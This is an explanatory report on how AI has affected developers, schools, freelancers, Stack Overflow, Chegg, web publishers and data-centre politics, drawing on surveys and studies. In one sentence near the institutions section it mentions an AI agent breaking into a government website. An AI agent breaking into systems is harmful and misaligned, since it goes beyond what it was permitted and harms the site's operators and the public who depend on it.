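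Marc Backes, a senior engineer, used to enjoy getting to the bottom of a technical problem. He now asks agents to do it, which he calls "definitely less fulfilling". His manager does not press him to use AI, but he uses it because he fears falling behind, and he finds keeping up almost impossible. Annie Wright, a therapist whose clients mostly work in technology, says they tell her they don't know who they are if their work gets automated. Both accounts appear in Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026).

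The same article quotes Willison, who finds his work "a lot more fulfilling" because he can finish projects alone that would once have needed a small team. He still finds the pace of new tools exhausting, even though he has no boss. In the JetBrains survey, 55% of developers said AI had made them more creative, and 46% felt less ownership of their code.

A separate survey, The State of Devs 2026, found about half of developers positive about AI and roughly 40% negative, according to the counts in *« C'est une période incertaine pour les développeurs »* (2026). Nearly half disagreed that AI had been good for their mental state. However, 62% had suffered burnout at some point in their careers, the same share as the year before. A career-long measure changes slowly, but the unchanged figure is still a reason for caution about blaming agents for an older problem.

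Developers' trust in AI depends on whether they can check its work. Almost half of Stack Overflow's respondents trusted AI when they could easily verify its output, but only 6.6% trusted it with important decisions. All of these surveys recruit volunteers, and Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow changed its question about AI use in 2026, so small differences between years mean little.

### Jobs for junior and senior developers

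Employment of young software developers began falling well before AI agents worked. In the first version of their payroll study, published in August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers kept growing. The fall began when AI could do little more than complete lines of code, and even in 2023 fewer than half of developers were using it. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom better explain why it began. The wider shortfall among young workers in AI-exposed occupations was still growing in mid-2026, but it covers many jobs besides software, so it cannot show how agents affected young developers.

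Experienced developers also report insecurity, even if they keep their jobs. In The State of Devs survey, nearly half of respondents had faced job insecurity, almost one in ten had been laid off in the previous nine months, and more than a quarter thought they would probably have to change career within five years for reasons beyond their control. The article does not break these answers down by seniority. Some employers now require AI skills, and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools, according to He and colleagues.

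The company that doubled its output did not shrink its development team. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold and pull requests per person about 2.1-fold, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting code by April 2026. Some of them were managers, whose output rose most, by about 86%, probably because many had written little code before.

At this company, adopting AI raised output by 27% among ordinary engineers and 42% among senior ones, but the difference could be due to chance. If firms prefer experienced developers, a stronger reason is the growing amount of code that someone has to judge. Junior developers used to learn to judge code by writing simple changes and getting comments from colleagues. Agents now write most of the company's changes, and the share that reviewers comment on has fallen by about half.

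## Schools and universities

Teachers set essays so that students learn by writing them and show what they understand. A teacher therefore cares who wrote the essay, whereas a customer who buys software need not care whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. ChatGPT could produce a passable essay in seconds from the day of its release, so it upset schools within weeks, before most of their students had tried it.

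### Why the essay stopped working as evidence

Schools had adapted to new tools before. Word processors changed how students produced essays, but teachers could still assume the argument was the student's own. Pocket calculators did more damage to arithmetic homework, and some exam boards responded by setting one paper with a calculator and one without. Students could also cheat long before 2022, but copied text could be traced and ghostwriters cost money, so most teachers accepted the risk.

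Free chatbots make a good essay weaker evidence that a student understands the topic. Suppose 60% of a class understands a topic, and 90% of those students write a good essay, as do 20% of the rest. A teacher who reads a good essay can then be 87% sure that its writer understands the topic. Now suppose a chatbot writes a good essay 90% of the time. If half of the students who don't understand the topic use it, her confidence should fall to 71%. If all of them use it, her confidence should fall to 60%, the same as before she read the essay.

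The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why chatbots were more disruptive than the word processor, which students simply got used to. Students might have got used to chatbots too, but essays no longer reliably measured what any student could do. Even students who never opened ChatGPT got less credit for a good essay, because a reader could not be sure they had written it. This problem arose while few students were using chatbots. *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now ‘Normal’* (Small, 2026) reports that only 13% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023, but a teacher had no way of knowing whether her class had handed in one chatbot essay or fifteen.

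### Bans, then detectors

New York City's school district, the largest in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on its networks and devices in the first week of January 2023, five weeks after the chatbot's release. In May its chancellor, David Banks, dropped the ban and wrote that the initial fear had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers. The ban had kept students from using ChatGPT in class, where a teacher could have watched them, but it had not addressed the main problem, which was that they could still use it at home to do their homework.

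Many schools and universities turned to detectors, programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that correctly identified 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. It withdrew the detector that July because it was not accurate enough.

Other detectors did worse on some writers. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven of them on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, and all seven mislabelled the same 18. They made almost no mistakes on the American essays. Detectors of this kind look for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays,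 the false alarms fell to about 12%. The sample was small and the detectors were early ones, so the 61% figure is weak evidence about the products schools buy now.

Even an accurate AI-writing detector wrongly flags many papers when it checks a large number of them. In August 2023, Vanderbilt University switched off the detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and a 1% false-alarm rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers.

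*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time British undergraduates in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. The most common reason for avoiding AI was the risk of being accused of cheating, cited by 42%, down from 53% a year earlier. One student who had never used AI to write an assignment described a "constant worry" that a detector would flag their work, and another avoided certain words in essays for the same reason.

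American teachers have mixed views on AI detection software. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) surveyed 545 preschool through high school teachers between 27 April and 5 May. It found that 36% considered the software reliable, 21% did not and 42% had never used it. Among those who had used it, about half relied on it at least a little to decide whether a student's work was their own, and 13% relied on it a lot.

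### How many students and teachers use AI

HEPI asked students whether they had ever used generative AI in various ways when preparing assessed work. By December 2025, 94% had. The share was 89% in the survey's previous edition and, according to *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025), 53% in the one before that. The 94% includes students who used it only once, for example to explain a concept. Explaining concepts was the most common use, at 61%, and about half had used it to summarise an article. A quarter had put AI-written text into their work after editing it, and 12% had put it in unedited, up from 3% two years earlier. These shares may be too low, since people under-report what their university might punish. Kortext, which sells an AI study tool, sponsors the survey.

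Pew Research Center has the most careful figures for American teenagers. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 and found that 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. Pew's figure for 2024 was 26% (The Star, *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds*, 2026), but that question covered only ChatGPT, so some of the doubling comes from the change in wording.

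RAND, an American research organisation, surveys the use of AI for homework. Its 2025 results are in *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), and MeriTalk SLG's *AI Use for Homework Jumps, Schools Urged to Clarify Rules* summarises them. RAND also surveys teachers. Its *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals* reports that nearly one in five was using AI for teaching in autumn 2023. By spring 2025 the share was 53% among those teaching English, maths or science, up more than 25 points in a year, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (Langreo, 2026) reports a similar rise in surveys by the trade newspaper Education Week.

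| Who | Said they had used | Earlier | Latest | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK undergraduates | Generative AI to prepare assessed work | 53% (2024 edition) | 94% (Dec 2025) | Freeman; Stephenson and Armstrong |
| US teenagers, 13–17 | Chatbots for schoolwork | 26% (2024, ChatGPT only) | 54% (autumn 2025) | The Star; McClain and colleagues |
| US students, middle school to college | AI for homework | 48% (May 2025) | 62% (Dec 2025) | MeriTalk SLG |
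| US teachers, main subjects | AI to plan or teach | Under 28% (spring 2024) | 53% (spring 2025) | Route Fifty |
| US teachers | AI in their work at all | 32% (2024) | 61% (2025) | Langreo |

In Pew's survey of American teenagers, 45% did no schoolwork with chatbots, 44% did a little or some of it, and 10% did all or most of it. Among teenagers in households earning less than $30,000 a year, 20% did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7% in households earning $75,000 or more. If heavy use harms learning, poorer teenagers will bear more of the harm. But a chatbot may also be the only tutor a poorer family can get, and the survey doesn't distinguish use that harms learning from use that serves as tutoring. Among British undergraduates, by contrast, students from better-off households are more likely to generate text with AI (59%, compared with 51% of the others).

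Teachers mostly use AI outside lessons. Of the 62% in the Ipsos poll who had used it for their work, 69% had made classroom materials with it and only 15% had used it to grade or comment on students' work. About a fifth of users said it saved them at least three hours a week, while 43% said it saved them less than an hour or no time. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports a similar pattern among British teachers, with 54% using AI to plan lessons and 11% using it while teaching.

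### Back to supervised work

In the HEPI survey, 65% of students agreed that their institution had changed how it assessed them "a lot" in response to generative AI, up from 56% a year earlier. Part of this change was a return to in-person exams. During the pandemic, many British universities replaced these with papers that students had 24 hours to complete at home, often with their books open. Some never switched back, and staff were already worried about cheating before ChatGPT appeared. AI then led more of them to switch back, at least at first.

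American schools have also moved toward work done by hand and in class. Because of AI, 39% of teachers in the Ipsos poll require more work by hand, 39% require more work in class, and 16% set less homework. Only 13% have redesigned assignments so that students may or must use AI. The sample includes many teachers of young children, who set few essays, so the shares are probably higher in secondary schools. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that sales of blue books, the paper booklets in which American students write exams, had risen by about 80% over two academic years at the University of California, Berkeley.

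Supervised assessment restores confidence in who did the work but tests a narrower range of skills. A two-hour exam shows what a student can recall and argue alone under pressure, but not whether she can spend three weeks finding sources and changing her mind. Oral exams can test understanding more flexibly, but at 15 minutes each, a lecturer with 200 students needs 50 hours to examine them all once. Some British universities now pair assessments that exclude AI with others that require it, which tests both sets of skills but makes more work for staff. A few students told HEPI that the new exams were simply harder, with no extra support.

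### What happens when the chatbot is taken away

Moving exams back under supervision lets schools see what students can do on their own, but it doesn't protect the other purpose of homework, which is practice. The best-known experiment on how AI affects practice found harm.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students in three grades at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the students practised problems, and then they sat a test without any help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a plain GPT-4 chatbot that would answer any question. A third group had GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but was given teachers' notes on each problem and instructed to give hints instead of answers.

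Students with GPT Base solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. On the test, the GPT Base group scored 17% worse than the students who had never had AI, which would lower an average of 60 marks out of 100 to about 50. The GPT Tutor group scored about the same as those without AI.

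*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, argues that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch", getting the answer without the effort that would have taught them the method. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, including the high achievers, were also too optimistic about how much they had learned. This may be because they had been getting more problems right.

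The plain chatbot solved only about half of the problems correctly, so wrong answers may have caused some of the harm. A 2026 model would make far fewer mistakes, but it would leave the student even less to do. The tutor's guardrails prevented the harm, but its hints did not raise test scores, even though they more than doubled the number of correct practice answers.

Some trials do find gains. In 2025 Greg Kestin and colleagues reported on a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard University. For one lesson, half the students studied at home with an AI tutor while the other half attended a class built around group problem-solving, and for the next lesson they swapped. Median learning gains were more than twice as large with the tutor, and students typically took less time. The instructors had written the tutor's lessons, supplied it with correct solutions and told it to go one step at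 a time. The trial shows that a carefully built tutor can teach introductory material well to highly selected students. The tests came right after each lesson, so the trial doesn't show how much students remembered a month later.

HEPI's report describes a study of medical students learning to diagnose virtual patients. Students with both an AI tool and feedback from lecturers did best, while those with only the tool did worst and were the most confident.

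Researchers know much less about longer-term effects. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, published by Stanford, cites a review that found more than 800 relevant papers but only 20 strong studies of cause and effect. None of those 20 tested tools for students in American schools, and most measured performance on a task soon afterwards. A trial by André Barcaui with 120 Brazilian undergraduates measured a longer-term effect, using a surprise test 45 days after they studied a topic. Those who had studied with ChatGPT averaged about 57%, compared with 68% for those who had studied without it. The trial covered a single course and some students missed the test, but it suggests that the Turkish result was not due only to students losing a familiar tool an hour earlier.

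An Anthropic study from January 2026 helps explain the difference between harmful and helpful use. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools with or without AI help. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the other group, and did not work significantly faster. Programmers who handed the coding to AI scored lowest, while those who asked it to explain ideas and then worked through the code themselves did about as well as those without AI.

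The studies mostly agree that AI helps students learn when they still have to produce the answer themselves, and hurts when it produces the answer for them. The type of task doesn't reliably show which is happening. A student who has AI summarise an article may use the time saved to think harder about it, or may never think about it at all. Students are also bad at telling the difference, because the harmful use feels like progress. In August 2026, Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* reported that 70% of American teenagers used AI for schoolwork, and classed nearly two-thirds of those users, or a little under half of all teenagers, as handing over critical thinking. The experiments make this a reasonable worry, but a survey of habits can't measure how much those students failed to learn.

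### What teachers, students and parents think

American teachers are more pessimistic about AI in schools than about AI in their own work. In a poll reported in Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students' critical thinking* (2026), 69% of teachers who used AI said it made them more productive. But 55% of all teachers said that "mostly just a shortcut" to avoid work described students' use of AI very or extremely well, and 3% said the same of the idea that AI helps weaker students catch up. Forty percent thought AI's impact on education was negative, 9% positive and 49% mixed. The negative share was 47% among teachers of older pupils, who set more written homework, and 32% among elementary school teachers. Three-quarters of teachers thought AI had bigger implications for schools than computers or the internet did.

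Students are using AI more while worrying that it harms critical thinking. In RAND's December 2025 survey, 67% said that more AI use for schoolwork would do so, up more than ten percentage points in ten months. CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework* reports that 78% of students who didn't use AI held this view, as did 60% of those who did. *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026) notes RAND researchers' caution that believing this does not make it true. British undergraduates are more positive. About half told HEPI that AI had improved their student experience, mostly by saving time and explaining things at any hour. Another 16% said it had made their experience worse, including one who wrote, "I'm not using my brain at all."

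Students and schools also disagree about what counts as cheating. In Pew's survey, 59% of teenagers said students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. Most students in RAND's survey saw nothing wrong with using AI to brainstorm or look up facts, but fewer than one in ten in middle or high school said their school allowed AI for homework, according to K-12 Dive. Only about a third said there was a schoolwide rule. Without a written policy, a student can believe she is using AI honestly in a way her teacher considers cheating.

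Parents are more permissive than the public debate suggests, partly because some don't know that their teenagers use chatbots. In the Pew survey, 58% would be fine with their teenager using a chatbot for schoolwork, but only 18% would accept its use for emotional support. Only 51% thought their teenager used chatbots at all, while 64% of the teenagers said they did. Parents still worry about the effects, and RAND found in 2025 that 61% of them and 55% of high school students expected more AI use to harm thinking skills. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, reported in HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, 64% of all adults called AI harmful for education. Some critics want it out of classrooms. The Century Foundation's *Americans Are United Against the Tech Takeover of Public Schools* cites a Brookings review of more than 400 studies, which concluded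 that AI tools "undermine children's foundational development". With so few strong studies, that conclusion is premature for schools in general, though the Turkish trial supports it for chatbots that simply give answers.

### An ordinary school day

Schools remain mostly normal in the sense that daily routines continue. In the Ipsos poll, 56% of teachers said their students did not use AI in the classroom on any day of an average week, and 74% said they never used it during lessons themselves. Pupils follow the same timetable and most still get homework. Universities have changed more, since 37% of British undergraduates now rely more on AI than on books, web pages and lecture notes, though 34% still rely more on those sources than on AI.

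Most people in schools seem to be coping. In spring 2026, 84% of American teachers were happy they had become teachers, compared with 80% in May 2023. The difference is within the margin of error, but the figure would not have risen if AI had put the profession in crisis. Still, 59% of teachers say AI is eroding trust between them and their students, and 57% say it makes it harder to tell what students know.

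Grades could become less informative about students for years without the change appearing in official statistics, because average grades could stay on trend. Parents, universities and employers would then know less about the students they were judging. Graduates in AI-exposed fields already struggle to find first jobs, and those who did their own work now have a harder time proving it.

Schools' clearest failure was adapting too slowly. New York City's schools dropped their ban on ChatGPT within five months, and AI detectors falsely accused some students of cheating. In spring 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, a third of American teachers said their school had a formal policy on students' use of AI, and 52% said their school had offered no guidance or that they weren't sure what the guidance was. Take-home essays had stopped being reliable evidence of students' own work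 within a single term, one of the clearest cases of abrupt change since 2022, while almost everything else about schools looked the same.

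## Freelance work and websites that answer questions

Freelance writers and translators began losing work within months of ChatGPT's release. Stack Overflow, where programmers ask each other for help, received about 109,000 new questions in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026. Schools could return to supervised exams when chatbots made essays an unreliable way to assess students, but people who sold short texts or supplied answers had no similar alternative because their customers could try ChatGPT for free and leave the same day.

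### Why these markets moved first

Chatbots replace cheap, low-stakes freelance work first, and an invented example shows why. A shop owner pays a freelancer $50 for each product description and has no commitment beyond the current order, so she can try a chatbot on the next one. Writing the request and checking the reply takes her 15 minutes, which costs $10 at $40 an hour. If one chatbot description in five contains a mistake that costs her $100, mistakes add an average of $20 per description. The total is $30, so she stops hiring the freelancer. But if a drug company used a chatbot to translate a safety leaflet and a mistake could cost it $50,000, even a 1% chance of one would add $500, which may be more than a translator charges.

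If AI takes over product descriptions, a company whose copywriter spends 30% of her week on them saves nothing until it cuts her hours or gives her other work. A freelancer who earns 30% of her income from descriptions loses that income as soon as her customers switch. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, by the same researchers as a freelancer study described below, adds that employment contracts adjust slowly and that AI cannot yet take over the full combination of tasks, such as meetings and managing people, in most jobs. Employers can hire fewer beginners, but that shrinks a workforce only as fast as people leave.

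Xiang Hui, one of those researchers, said of online freelancing that "there is little friction in this marketplace", according to WashU Olin's *Study* (2023). Websites that answer questions have even less friction, since a visitor can leave by typing the question somewhere else.

### What happened to freelancers

Hui, Reshef and Zhou used work histories from Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelancers, to compare the change in earnings among freelancers in writing-related services with the change among freelancers whose work AI affected less. They found that after ChatGPT's release writers got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). The jobs that writers still won must therefore have paid less on average.

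Freelancers with the best records lost the most. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* reports that each additional 1% of past earnings was associated with a further 0.5% drop in jobs and a further 1.7% drop in monthly income. These rates can hold only for small differences in past earnings, because at 1.7% per 1%, someone who had earned 60% more would have lost her whole income. The direction is still striking, since experienced employees in exposed occupations have mostly kept their jobs. Customers may see less reason to pay extra for an excellent writer when a chatbot gives them decent text for free.

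Demirci, Hannane and Zhu's *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2024) measured demand for freelance work. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, it used 1.4 million job posts from a leading freelancing platform between July 2021 and July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for work that AI could easily automate fell by 21% compared with posts for manual work. Posts for writing fell by 30%, for software and web development by 21%, and for engineering by 10%. Image-generating programs led to a 17% fall in posts for the work they could do.

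The 21% is much larger than the 2% on Upwork, partly because the studies counted different things. A freelancer can keep winning jobs in a shrinking market if others leave it. The 2025 review describes another study of writing and translation, where the number of active freelancers fell but demand fell faster, so those who stayed faced more competition for the remaining work. If the pandemic boom in online work faded faster for writing than for work less exposed to AI, all of these comparisons overstate AI's effect.

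*AI and Jobs* (2023), by Qiao and colleagues, found that translators' work and earnings on a freelance platform fell significantly after ChatGPT's release, while those of web developers rose. This seems to conflict with the fall in software posts that Demirci's team found, although developers can earn more from fewer, larger projects. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that Teutloff and colleagues found demand for writing and translation fell most for short jobs. Demand rose for skilled freelancers in fields such as machine learning, where AI helps with the work but cannot replace the worker, and fell for novices in those fields. Using Upwork data, Hui's team found that image generators reduced the employment and earnings of artists, even highly rated ones.

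Freelancers can also gain from AI at first and then lose, as Qiao's team found in some markets when it compared the effects of the original ChatGPT and the stronger GPT-4. A tool that speeds up a web developer raises her income until customers can build the page without her, and then her income falls. Demirci's data end in July 2023, and image generators and coding agents have improved greatly since then. The studies therefore show how quickly the losses began, but they are poor guides to what a translator or illustrator earns in 2026.

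### Stack Overflow

Anyone could read the questions and answers on Stack Overflow, so one programmer's solution could help others who later had the same problem. The site was shrinking long before ChatGPT, and its earlier rate of decline gives a rough idea of what would have happened if ChatGPT had not been released. The actual figures below come from PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. The last column assumes that the average decline between 2016 and 2022, about 8% a year, continued.

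| Year | New questions | If the earlier decline had continued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2.18 million | – |
| 2022 | 1.34 million | – |
| 2023 | 0.79 million | 1.23 million |
| 2024 | 0.40 million | 1.13 million |
| 2025 | 0.11 million | 1.05 million |

By 2025 the site received about a tenth of the questions it would have received if the earlier decline had continued. Questions fell faster from 2020 to 2022, by about 15% a year, but even at that pace the site would have received more than 800,000 in 2025. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives a count of 969 for September 2026. Monthly counts depend on the date of the query, because the public database omits questions that have since been deleted. Older questions have had longer to be deleted, so the true fall is probably steeper.

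Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, tested whether ChatGPT caused the break. They compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with posts on four sites where ChatGPT should have mattered less. Two were its Russian-language version and a Chinese counterpart, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were mathematics forums, because early ChatGPT was bad at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to these sites. They call this a lower bound, since some people on the other four sites were using ChatGPT too.

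Posts by new and expert users fell by similar amounts, and the votes posts received hardly changed. The fall was largest for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, where ChatGPT had the most text to learn from. This is what one would expect if programmers were asking the chatbot instead.

Other explanations account for the slow decline better than for the collapse. Programmers had complained for years that moderators closed their questions as duplicates and treated beginners harshly. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% met obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained downvotes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* adds that developers had moved to video tutorials and, from about 2020, to friendlier groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram. Yet people asked 1.3 million questions in 2022. The site's reputation probably made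 the collapse worse, because programmers who disliked asking there had little reason to stay once they could ask elsewhere.

Stack Overflow, which also sells tools that help other firms organise their internal knowledge, has done better as a company than its public forum has. Its owner reported 12% revenue growth for Stack Overflow and a sister business together, mainly because of Stack Overflow, according to Techzine's *What does the drought at Stack Overflow teach us?*. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's head of community wrote that 64% of surveyed developers visited less often for simple questions, but that they reported asking harder ones and coming to check AI's answers. The public site gets fewer than a thousand questions a month, so few of them can be asking those harder questions there.

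### Chegg

Chegg sold students subscriptions to worked answers to homework problems. Its shares lost almost half their value in a day in May 2023, after its chief executive told investors that ChatGPT was slowing new sign-ups. UCLA Anderson Review explains that Chegg and Stack Overflow were hit early because their users, students and programmers, were the first to take up chatbots. Other websites had too few early adopters among their visitors for the effect to be noticeable.

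A share price reflects what investors expect, so the crash is weak evidence of how many students had already left. Chegg was in trouble before ChatGPT. Its shares had roughly halved in one day in November 2021, when enrolment fell after the first years of the pandemic. But investors were right to expect its business to shrink. In October 2025 Chegg said it would cut 45% of its staff, and blamed both AI and a fall in visitors from Google.

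### When the search page gives the answer

Most websites lost visitors later than Stack Overflow did, and for a different reason. In May 2024 Google began showing all its American users AI Overviews, summaries that appear above the usual links. Readers could now get AI answers without choosing to use a chatbot.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For some of them, the extension hid Google's AI summaries and moved the links up. About 42% of searches triggered a summary. On those searches, people clicked on ordinary links 0.61 times per search when the summary was hidden and 0.38 times when they could see it. In a later version of the analysis, described in ProMarket, summaries cut these clicks by 39.8% and raised the share of searches with no click by 34.5%.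 People did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more often.

A second experiment, by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University, found an effect in the same direction. The result was less precise because Google changed the code of its pages halfway through and the extension stopped working. Over the whole experiment, the extension hid only about half of the summaries, according to Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks*.

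Wikipedia's losses look smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared search visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the German and French versions of the same articles. The study ran to December 2024, when the summaries were not standard in the European countries where most readers of those versions live. English articles lost 5.45% of their search visits relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole loss fell on American visits, it would be 12% to 14% of them. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views fell roughly 8% in 2025 and blamed social media as well as AI.

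Publishers' traffic from Google search fell by a third worldwide in the year to November 2025, by 38% in the United States and by 17% in Europe, according to data from the analytics firm Chartbeat cited in Tobitt (2026), *‘Search isn’t dead, it’s fragmenting’*. Over two years, small publishers lost 60% of their search visits and large ones 22%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands AI Search Links Without New Click Data*. The German media group Bauer announced that it would close a digital subsidiary with 160 jobs, and named the loss of clicks to AI summaries as one of three reasons.

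Google disputes that AI has done this much damage. Liz Reid, its head of search, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" over the year, and that reports of dramatic declines often relied on flawed methods or on changes that came before the AI features (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great*). She has since argued that the summaries mostly remove "bounce clicks", visits in which someone finds a fact and goes straight back to the search page. Search Engine Journal's *Google Pushes “Bounce Clicks” Explanation For AI Overview Traffic Loss* notes that Google has never published the data behind this claim.

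Google's claim about total traffic and publishers' claims about their own losses could both be true. Search visits to the 40,000 biggest American websites of all kinds fell by only 2.5% in 2025, according to Tobitt. Summaries alone are unlikely to explain a loss of a third. If they appear on 42% of searches and remove 40% of the clicks there, the loss is about 17%, assuming clicks are spread evenly across searches. Publishers could lose more if their subjects trigger summaries more often. Readers moving to TikTok and Reddit, and other boxes already crowding search pages, probably explain some of the rest. The fall was larger in the United States, where the summaries arrived first, which suggests that AI contributed but does not show how much.

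Britain's competition regulator gave Google until 3 December 2026 to show British publishers how many clicks its AI features send them. Digiday's *Google expands AI search click data to publishers globally* reports that Google announced before the deadline that it would give the figures to publishers worldwide. One executive was "pleasantly surprised" by a click rate above 1%, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*. Only an experiment like Agarwal and Sen's, not these figures, can measure how many people would have clicked if there had been no summary.

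### What readers noticed

Most participants in that experiment did not realise what the researchers had changed. Those without summaries reported finding information as easily as those with them. The summaries may still have given people answers faster, since surveys can miss a difference of a few seconds. They reduced clicks by about two-fifths on searches where they appeared.

The switch to AI felt like a minor convenience to the many people asking questions and a sudden loss to the few who had made a living answering them. Suppose a million people a month each save 20 seconds because they no longer visit a site that employs five people. Together they save about 5,600 hours, several times what the five employees work in a month, yet none of them would tell a pollster that AI had changed their life. The five employees would, but they are too few to show up in a national survey. The title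 of ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* suggests that programmers who stopped using Stack Overflow also saw the change as minor.

Solutions posted on Stack Overflow were available to other programmers and to the companies that train AI models, but a solution found with a chatbot stays in the programmer's own chat history. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that future models will have less human writing to learn from. Nobody yet knows whether models can learn about new software from manuals and code alone. If they can't, programmers will get worse answers about new tools and have fewer places to check them.

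## Whether institutions have kept up

Some people who have never opened a chatbot have had to deal with AI, because a company wants to build a data centre near their home or because an AI agent broke into a website their government runs. They can't adapt by changing their own habits, so whether AI is "manageable" for them, to use Altman's word, depends on whether governments, courts and AI companies can cope.

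Institutions are keeping up with AI if people notice its harms, someone has the power and skill to respond, and the response arrives before the next generation of AI. Many American schools did not keep up, since they still had no policy on chatbots more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Limited damage doesn't prove that institutions are keeping up, because a society can also be lucky.

### Data centres and the Texas pause

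AI companies train and run their models in data centres, buildings full of computers, and the largest use as much electricity as a city. About two-thirds of Americans don't want one nearby. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which seven in ten opposed one in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Opposition in other 2026 polls ranges from 61% of likely voters (Cawley, *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US*, 2026) to 75% of registered voters (TechRadar, *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*). The poll of registered voters also found that strong support had fallen from 13% to 4% in a year.

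American opinion of data centres worsened quickly in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) compares surveys from January and August. The share of adults who thought data centres were mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby rose from 30% to 49%, and the share who thought they were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%. Many Americans know little about data centres. In August, 12% had never heard of them, and CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* found in June that few claimed to know a lot about them. But most new projects are in rural areas, where the share expecting harm to neighbours' quality of life rose from 28% to 45%, so some of the opposition probably comes from people with a project near them.

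Half of Americans also told Pew that data centres are mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38% in January. The evidence on actual bills is mixed, because a data centre can raise or lower them. Suppose a utility spends $30 million a year on its grid and covers this by charging a million households $30 each. A data centre then moves in and pays the utility $10 million a year. If serving it requires $5 million a year of new equipment, each household's share falls to $25, but if it requires $20 million, the share rises to $40.

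Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew fastest tended to see inflation-adjusted prices fall between 2019 and 2024, a period that precedes most of the current building boom. But in the grid region that runs from New Jersey to Illinois, the independent market monitor blamed data centres for about $9.3 billion of the cost of reserving power stations for 2025–26, which customers pay through their bills. New demand seems to help households where the grid has spare capacity and hurt them where power is scarce.

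The Texas government tried to act on these worries. Governor Greg Abbott had welcomed the industry, but on 3 August 2026 he ordered an audit of all data centres seeking to connect to the state's power grid (Cobler, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, 2026). The same day, ERCOT, which operates the grid, stopped approving power for new data centres of 75 megawatts or more (The National Law Review, *Texas Large Loads*). In September Abbott also halted state permits for data centres and told regulators to make them pay for all the electrical infrastructure they need (Mondaq, *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*, 2026).

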